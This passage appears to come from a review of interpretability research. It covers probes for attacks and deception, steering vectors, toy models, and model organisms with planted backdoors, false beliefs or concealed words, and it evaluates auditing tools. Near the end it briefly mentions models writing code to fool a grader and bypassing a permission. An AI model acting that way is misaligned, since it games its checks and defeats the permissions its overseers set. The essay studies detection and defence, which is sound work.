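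A second stage again helped: when the researchers passed the 8% of inputs on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. No probe was best on every kind of input. The ten-token probe missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini. Their long inputs were still constructed, so the 3.03% may not apply to other long inputs, such as the log of an agent that has been working for hours.

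### Sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had hoped that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would generalise better, but mostly found that they did not. In one 2025 test, the team's Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts, then applied them to prompts from other distributions. Probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse than linear probes on raw activations. Because of this and parallel work, the team deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

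*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly reports that, under difficult conditions, probes on these features did not consistently beat the baselines. It also warns that how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations may be a poor predictor of how useful it is for such tasks.

The earlier example of risky requests fits Joshi and colleagues' explanation that the training data leaves open which features should generalise. If every risky request mentions medicine, a feature for medical vocabulary fits the labels as well as one for risk. The features could still help a researcher see which cue the probe had picked up, but that wouldn't improve the probe's score unless she then changed the data.

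### More varied data and a few real examples

Checkervarty measured how much probes improve with better training data. Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma 3 27B for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote up to 590 examples per concept. They were given either a general prompt, which defined the concept and gave an example, or a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the test data. The table gives the mean AUROC across the four generators at 590 examples, next to the score of a probe trained on the test distribution.

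| Concept | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Trained on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 or higher |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Describing the expected conversations helped most where the general prompt had done worst. Generating more examples was less reliable. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote instruction-following data from the general prompt, the score fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590. The extra examples may have taught the probe more about how Llama writes.

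The concepts differ because examples of one kind of conversation do not always help with another. For instruction-following, the kinds include needless refusals, replies that contradict a document, and replies that drift back to an earlier question. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind and tested them on the others, first with generated examples and then with examples from the real datasets:

| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, generated data | AUROC on other kinds, real data |
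|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The order is the same in both columns, but every score is lower on real data. Someone with only the generated examples would conclude that instruction-following transfers fairly well between kinds, but on real examples it barely beats chance. The generated conversations were probably more alike than the real ones.

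This matters for deciding how much data to generate. Checkervarty estimates how many times more examples a mixed training set needs than a set of one kind as

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

where K is the number of kinds and T the AUROC on other kinds. For instruction-following, K is 6. The real data gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The generated data gives only 3.0, when the measured value there was about 5. The estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 real test sets but only 8 of 13 generated ones, so it can rank concepts more safely than it can set a budget.

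Even with a large amount of data, probes trained on generated examples of the same kind as the test data levelled off at scores of 0.84 to 0.96, while probes trained on real examples of that kind reached 0.99 or higher. Using prompts that a language model wrote after being shown real samples raised the score by as much as 0.23 on some test sets.

The study makes training without real data look slightly better than it is, because it used real examples from the same sources to decide when to stop training each probe. Some of its "real" test sets are also partly constructed. For example, one pairs helpful replies from actual conversations with templated refusals. A single researcher tested only three concepts, so the figures are a rough guide to other concepts.

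A few labelled examples from the data the probe will run on can close much of the remaining gap. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 such examples, half of them high-stakes, already improved their probe. With more examples, it outperformed their best prompted language model. Even with 256 real examples, training on both real and synthetic data worked better than training on the real examples alone. They did not give the finetuned language models the same extra examples, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of monitor benefits more.

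Finding those examples may be the hardest part. If one conversation in 1,000 is positive, finding 16 positive examples would require checking about 16,000 randomly chosen conversations. Searching with an existing monitor is faster, but it finds only the kinds of cases that monitor already catches.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty with only 1 to 10 real positive examples. Keeping many negative examples worked better on average than discarding most of them to balance the data. Having a language model write variations on the positive examples helped about as much as doubling their number, but too many variations made the probe worse.

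Developers can also broaden the training data from the start. *Telling FIBS* (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of datasets to train lie detectors. Constructed data, mostly existing datasets with follow-up questions added, makes up 76% of the transcripts. Only 5.5% contain a model's reasoning, so anyone monitoring a reasoning model would have to test that case separately. The obedience results are a reason to check which properties the data separates as well as how broad it is. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe needed only simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, because some of its training examples separated truth from obedience.

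### Steering vectors

Researchers often build steering vectors from the same kind of contrast. They average the activations on examples with a property, subtract the average on examples without it, and use the difference as the vector. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods, including prompting, probing and steering, before more complicated ones.

The vector also reflects whatever else differed between the two sets of examples. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe whose direction comes from a single pair, the answers "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" MacDiarmid and colleagues had introduced it in 2024 and used it successfully to catch planted backdoors. On Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 0.325 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt and 0.046 on the obedience test. If a developer added a direction like this to make a model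 more honest, she might instead change how closely the model follows instructions. This is a prediction from detection results, and confirming it would require an experiment that changes the activations.

An expected transfer test of a steering vector has to measure behaviour on real conversations. For example, a developer might predict that her honesty vector, at a strength she chose using constructed questions, will reduce false statements in replies to users. She takes 1,000 real conversations, cuts each off before one of the model's replies, and has the model write that reply with and without the vector. She can't use the rest of the conversation to judge the new replies, because the user's next message responded to the original reply.

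A steering vector's average effect can hide serious failures. Suppose the vector lowers the probability of a false statement by 10 percentage points in 600 conversations, raises it by 10 points in 300, and has no effect in 100. The average probability falls by 3 points, so the vector looks weak but harmless, even though it makes the model less truthful in 30% of conversations. To detect this, a researcher has to sample several replies per conversation both with and without the vector, because a single pair of replies can differ by chance.

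She also needs a random vector of the same length as a control, since any large change to the activations could make replies shorter or vaguer and so reduce the number of false statements. A plain instruction to be truthful is also a useful baseline. If it works as well as the steering vector, the experiment gives her little reason to change the activations.

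## Toy models and models with planted behaviours

A researcher who finds a circuit, feature or probe with synthetic inputs can test it unchanged on real data, because the network stays the same. She can't do this with a finding about a toy model, because the toy model's parts, such as the attention heads of a small transformer trained on number problems, have no counterparts in Llama. She first has to restate the finding as something she could look for in any model, such as an algorithm or a pattern in the activations. If she restates it badly, the transfer test can fail even though the original idea was right.

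Toy models and language models are also trained differently. A toy model learns a single task, while a language model learns to predict all kinds of text and may acquire the same ability in another way. Because both the network and the data change, a failed transfer test doesn't show which one caused the failure. The researcher can separate the two by giving the ordinary model the toy model's inputs, for example by writing the number problems out as text.

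### In-context learning as gradient descent

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For instance, a model shown several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" can often label the next one. The standard way to train a network is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on training examples. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that a transformer learning in context carries out gradient descent internally while it processes the prompt.

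Their argument starts from linear regression, where the task is to find a matrix W so that Wx predicts y. Given N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

where η is the step size. If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

ΔW x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

An attention layer can calculate the same sum. It takes the dot product xᵢ · x of each earlier input with the new one, then adds up the earlier answers, weighted in proportion to these products. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η is 0.4. Gradient descent moves W from 0 to 2, so it predicts 6 for an input of 3. The attention layer gets 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6. The match is exact only if the layer leaves out softmax, which ordinary transformers use to turn the products into weights that add up to 1.

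Such weights exist, but training might not find them, so von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers containing only this simplified attention on random regression problems. Most problems had ten examples, each with ten input numbers. A trained one-layer model made almost exactly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, even when the inputs were on a different scale from those in training. Weights partway between the trained and hand-built ones worked equally well. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but expected their results to explain only a limited part of the process.

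These experiments show that a transformer can learn to do gradient descent in context. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) asked whether models trained on ordinary text do this too. They pointed out that the toy models were trained and tested on sequences of regression examples, a form that ordinary text rarely takes.

They also compared the hand-built weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the hand-built matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues had noted, only the product of those two matrices has to match their construction, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product.

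Their argument from the order of the examples is stronger. Gradient descent averages the error over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA eight examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), even with versions of gradient descent that are somewhat sensitive to order. This rules out exact equivalence to gradient descent, but a model could still do something close to it while giving more weight to recent examples.

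In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning directly, using one to eight labelled examples from each of four text classification datasets. They either put the examples in LLaMA's prompt, or fine-tuned LLaMA on them and then gave it the test question alone. In some runs they fine-tuned the whole model, and in others only one matrix in a middle or deep layer, where the toy studies suggested the learning might happen. They compared accuracy, the ten most probable next tokens, and the probabilities of the tokens that appeared in both lists.

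In-context learning and fine-tuning differed on all three measures. The ten most probable tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. In-context learning was usually more accurate. On a dataset of news topics, fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.42 with 8 examples and needed 512 to reach 0.69. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may use the examples to recognise a task it already knows. They could not test every subset of the weights, so they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

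A separate study had reported evidence of the equivalence in a full-sized language model on ordinary classification tasks. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated that comparison and added an untrained model as a control. An untrained model can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows to gradient descent must have another cause. The scores below measure whether fine-tuning changes the model's attention in the same direction as examples in the prompt do. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

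| Dataset | Attention output, trained | Attention output, untrained | Attention pattern, trained | Attention pattern, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The untrained model did at least as well as the trained one on four of the five datasets for attention output, but the trained model was clearly ahead on SST5 and Subj for attention patterns. The paper's statement that untrained models score at least as well is therefore too broad. The original study also rescaled the activations before comparing them, and Deutch and colleagues show that two large random changes can score 0.25 after this rescaling.

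Deutch and colleagues also noted that when a model processes a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in fine-tuning the update to a layer also depends on later layers. They therefore tried a variant of gradient descent that updates each layer using only that layer's own prediction of the next token. Average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention patterns, which is still low.

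Deutch and colleagues separate this result from the claim about toy models. In the toy models, gradient descent adjusts a small regression model that exists only in the activations, whereas in the study they re-examined, it is proposed to adjust the language model itself. Evidence against that proposal does not rule out that a language model runs a small regression in its activations.

Later theoretical work has connected in-context learning to weight changes in a different way. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that, in a simplified transformer block, adding context has the same effect as leaving it out and changing the weights of the MLP layer. The basic algebra is short. If the context changes the layer's input from a to a + d, and W is the layer's first weight matrix, then

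W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ / (a · a)) a

The right-hand side has the original input and a changed matrix. The equation holds for any weights and any nonzero a, even in an untrained network, so no experiment on a language model could contradict it. To make a testable claim about learning, the theory also has to predict how a given set of examples will change the matrix.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in the text, to later blocks and to more realistic blocks with normalisation. They checked the extended result on simple regression tasks and mentioned large models as a possible next step.

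### Simplified models and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. The simplified network is a kind of toy model of the original, and it too can behave differently on new data.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on two-layer transformers trained to predict brackets. The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open. The trained models did this almost perfectly on strings with new arrangements of brackets, and about 75% of the time on strings with deeper nesting.

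The researchers then simplified the vectors that the second layer uses to decide where to attend. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original kept working but the simplified model often gave different answers. A researcher who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

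Another simplification caused the opposite error. The researchers made the model attend only to the highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting. Unlike the reduction to four dimensions, this simplification used no data, so its failure can't come from an unrepresentative sample.

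Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on real data, using four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. When they simplified one head that appears to be an induction head, agreement on words repeated from earlier in the function was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

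Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, even though depth had caused problems in the bracket strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that real code contains other clues to the next bracket, so a small error in the attention matters less. The gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords than for closing brackets and repeated words. A researcher relying on the toy model would therefore have correctly predicted that simplified models can fail on new data, but wrongly predicted that deeper nesting would cause the failure.

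### Ablations and attention patterns in 270 transformers

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings as valid or invalid. A model could fit the training data perfectly either by checking that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. Both rules accept "()(())" and reject "(()))". They disagree on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested, and the researchers kept all such strings for the test.

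The problem is the same as with the indirect object templates, where several rules give the same answer on every sentence. Here the models did learn different rules. All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but on the test strings some consistently followed the counting rule and others mostly followed the nesting rule. A third group, all one-layer models, judged the test strings by their first symbol alone, a rule they did not use on familiar strings.

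Li and colleagues tried to predict from familiar strings alone which rule a model would follow. They looked for attention heads that track depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Depth falls below zero only when a string breaks the nesting rule, and these heads consistently separated positions with negative depth from the rest. Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings. This was also true for two-layer and three-layer models separately, so it isn't only because one-layer models never learned the rule.

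The results were different for ablation, in which the researchers replaced every head's attention with equal attention to all earlier positions. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average, but it often changed accuracy on the test strings a lot. Across the models, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. A researcher who ablated attention only on familiar strings would have concluded that it hardly mattered, which was wrong for many of the models on new strings.

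Ablation changed accuracy so little on familiar strings that much of the difference between models there may be noise, which would partly explain the low correlation. Even so, a researcher with only familiar data would have no way to see the larger effects. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. They conclude that the lack of an ablation effect on familiar data is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

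The heads that predicted the nesting rule did not always help the model follow it. Ablation made models worse at following the rule if they had heads that consistently attended to positions below zero, but better if they had heads that switched between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ended. The ablation flattened every head at once, so it can't show what any one head contributed. About a quarter of the switching heads did not switch on the test strings and always attended to positions below zero.

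Li and colleagues argue that an observation can help with prediction even if it doesn't identify a cause. Their approach requires many models, because they found the link between the heads and the rule by comparing models whose behaviour on new strings was already known. This limits its use on large language models, since nobody has 270 independently trained copies of one. The unfamiliar strings were also synthetic, so the study tests transfer to new data of the same kind.

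### Networks with known circuits

When researchers search for a circuit in an ordinary model, they have no correct answer to check the result against. The tool Tracr provides one by compiling a program directly into a transformer's weights. But unlike trained transformers, compiled ones have mostly zero weights and no superposition. A search method that works on them may be taking advantage of these properties.

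Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *INTERPBENCH*, a benchmark of 86 small transformers meant to be more realistic while still having known circuits. They trained 85 to follow Tracr programs and one to follow a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

Suppose a program adds two numbers and answers "yes" if the sum is above 10. The researchers assign one attention head to hold the sum. They run the network on 3 and 4, but copy in that head's activation from a run on 6 and 7. The program would answer "yes" if its sum changed from 7 to 13, so they train the network to do the same. This makes the assigned head carry the sum, but other heads might also influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, that the answer stay "no" when they copy in the activation of a head with no assigned role. They trained the 16 models in their main evaluation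 until every model met both requirements on every validation example.

They compared their networks with compiled networks and with networks that learned the same tasks by ordinary training. In the example they show, the distribution of weights in one layer was much closer to that of the ordinarily trained network than to that of the compiled one. They also ran a circuit search called ACDC on all three kinds of network, ablated the components it rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. They repeated this with stricter and looser settings for 11 tasks. Accuracy in their networks tracked accuracy in the ordinarily trained ones more closely than accuracy in the compiled networks did.

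The "natural" networks in this comparison were themselves toy models, each trained on one small task. The benchmark's networks resembled these small networks more closely than compiled networks did, but this doesn't show that they resemble language models, which perform many tasks with the same components. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because each network has so few features.

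Gupta and colleagues say that even the known circuits may not be entirely correct. Replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with averages or with activations from other inputs had no effect, but setting them to zero did. They also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

The special training may have affected the benchmark's ranking of search methods too. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat two methods that rely on gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each activation would affect the output. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to meet the requirements perfectly. If so, those two methods might do better on ordinary models. Small gradients don't prevent every gradient-based method from working well, though, since another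 one did about as well as ACDC.

Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case check, which is the usual reason for testing on synthetic cases first. That reason applies here only if the method itself causes the failure, rather than an oddity of the networks such as their small gradients.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Model organisms are closer to deployed models than these small transformers are, because researchers make them by fine-tuning ordinary language models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the behaviours planted in model organisms can be much too easy to detect.

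They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the beginnings of 10,000 texts from a general collection unrelated to the planted behaviour. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activation in a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences over all the texts.

They interpreted this average difference in two ways. First, they converted it into a list of related words, which included "Culinary" for a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes. Second, they used it as a steering vector on the fine-tuned model. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered baking model produced something like the opening of a scientific cake recipe.

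To measure how much this information helps, the researchers gave it to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked what the model had been fine-tuned for. Other agents could only chat with the two versions of the model. The test covered 33 model organisms of four types, built from seven language models. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers, and some had been trained to conceal a word. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

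| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Identified the general purpose (2 or more) | Also found specific details (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The paper claims that the activation differences made the agent over 30 times better at finding details, a figure that comes from comparing 30% with 1%. With a baseline that low, one or two more successes would change the ratio greatly. The difference between 91% and 39% is a better measure of the advantage. The chat-only agents did very well on the secret-word models, which openly described the game they had been trained to play.

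Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always giving text about cakes a higher probability. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace with the original model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tried. In two of them, it improved predictions on ordinary text, as expected if fine-tuning had biased the model towards its topic even in unrelated text. In the third, a small Gemma, predictions on ordinary text got slightly worse, but similar replacements along unrelated directions worsened them about as much.

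Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. Traces of narrow fine-tuning also remained readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training, so the difference included the effects of both kinds of training. A method that finds planted behaviours by detecting these traces may therefore find nothing when a behaviour comes from broad training. Researchers could check for this by giving the activation differences to a baseline agent. If the agent does as well as their new method, success on those model organisms is weak evidence that the method will work elsewhere.

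As their main remedy, Minder and colleagues propose mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above 2. But the mixing also weakened the planted facts, especially in a small Llama model, so it can make the behaviour itself harder to find as well as removing the artificial clue. Using fewer fine-tuning documents had the same drawback, and an attempt to suppress the trace during fine-tuning had limited success.

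Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible to the training data while checking that the model still learns the behaviour. They can't be sure that this removes every artefact. A model organism that passes their test lacks one known clue to the planted behaviour, but researchers still need to try their methods on behaviours that nobody planted.

### Tools tested on behaviours that nobody planted

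In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, ran such a test and introduced CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviours in a model's responses and looks for their causes. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt in a set the researchers choose. An AI investigator picks out an unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. Another model judges whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

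In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error involving a function for random numbers. The investigator attributed the error to the names of the function's parameters, so renaming them should prevent it. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat such explanations as correct answers, because a language model wrote them and may have left something out. They score only the outcomes of edits such as this renaming, which they can measure.

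They used these outcomes to test three interpretability tools. The first was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second was a natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions. The third was a sparse autoencoder. All three had helped investigators in earlier auditing games, where the aim is to discover what someone has trained into a model.

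In the test, an AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript, a description of the behaviour and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of the tools up to five times. Agents that used a tool predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript, whichever tool they used. The result was the same for two target models and three families of predictor, and after manual and automated attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

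The tools sometimes provided useful information. In the coding example, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent see that the parameter names were the cause. In other cases the output missed the relevant information or misled the agent, which cancelled out the gains. The output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could already see both in the transcript. The agent needed to know that one caused the other, and the output almost never stated this.

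This is close to an expected transfer test of the tools. Success on planted behaviours gave a reason to expect some benefit on unplanned ones, but the measurement showed none. However, the task changed along with the models. In an auditing game, the task is to find what someone trained into a model, whereas in CHIVE it is to judge whether a particular edit will change a response. The tools may have failed because the new models lacked traces of narrow fine-tuning, or because the tools are poor at answering causal questions. Researchers could test this by asking CHIVE's kind of question about planted behaviours. If the tools helped there, the difference between the models would be the more likely explanation.

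Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, to investigate more complicated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. The model may represent such behaviour more distinctly than simple behaviour, which would make the tools more useful. System cards also often include claims about what a model believed, which an edited prompt doesn't test directly.

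But those claims often imply a cause. If a system card reports that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission, readers will infer that the model would not have bypassed it otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as only suggestive until the tools do better on questions with checkable answers. They also propose that system cards distinguish what a tool revealed from what a reader could already see in the transcript.

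The experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, then tested them on prompts with a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. The training data contained no such hints, but both models got much better at predicting whether removing the hint would change their answer. Here, training on behaviours that nobody had planned improved performance on a test that researchers had constructed.
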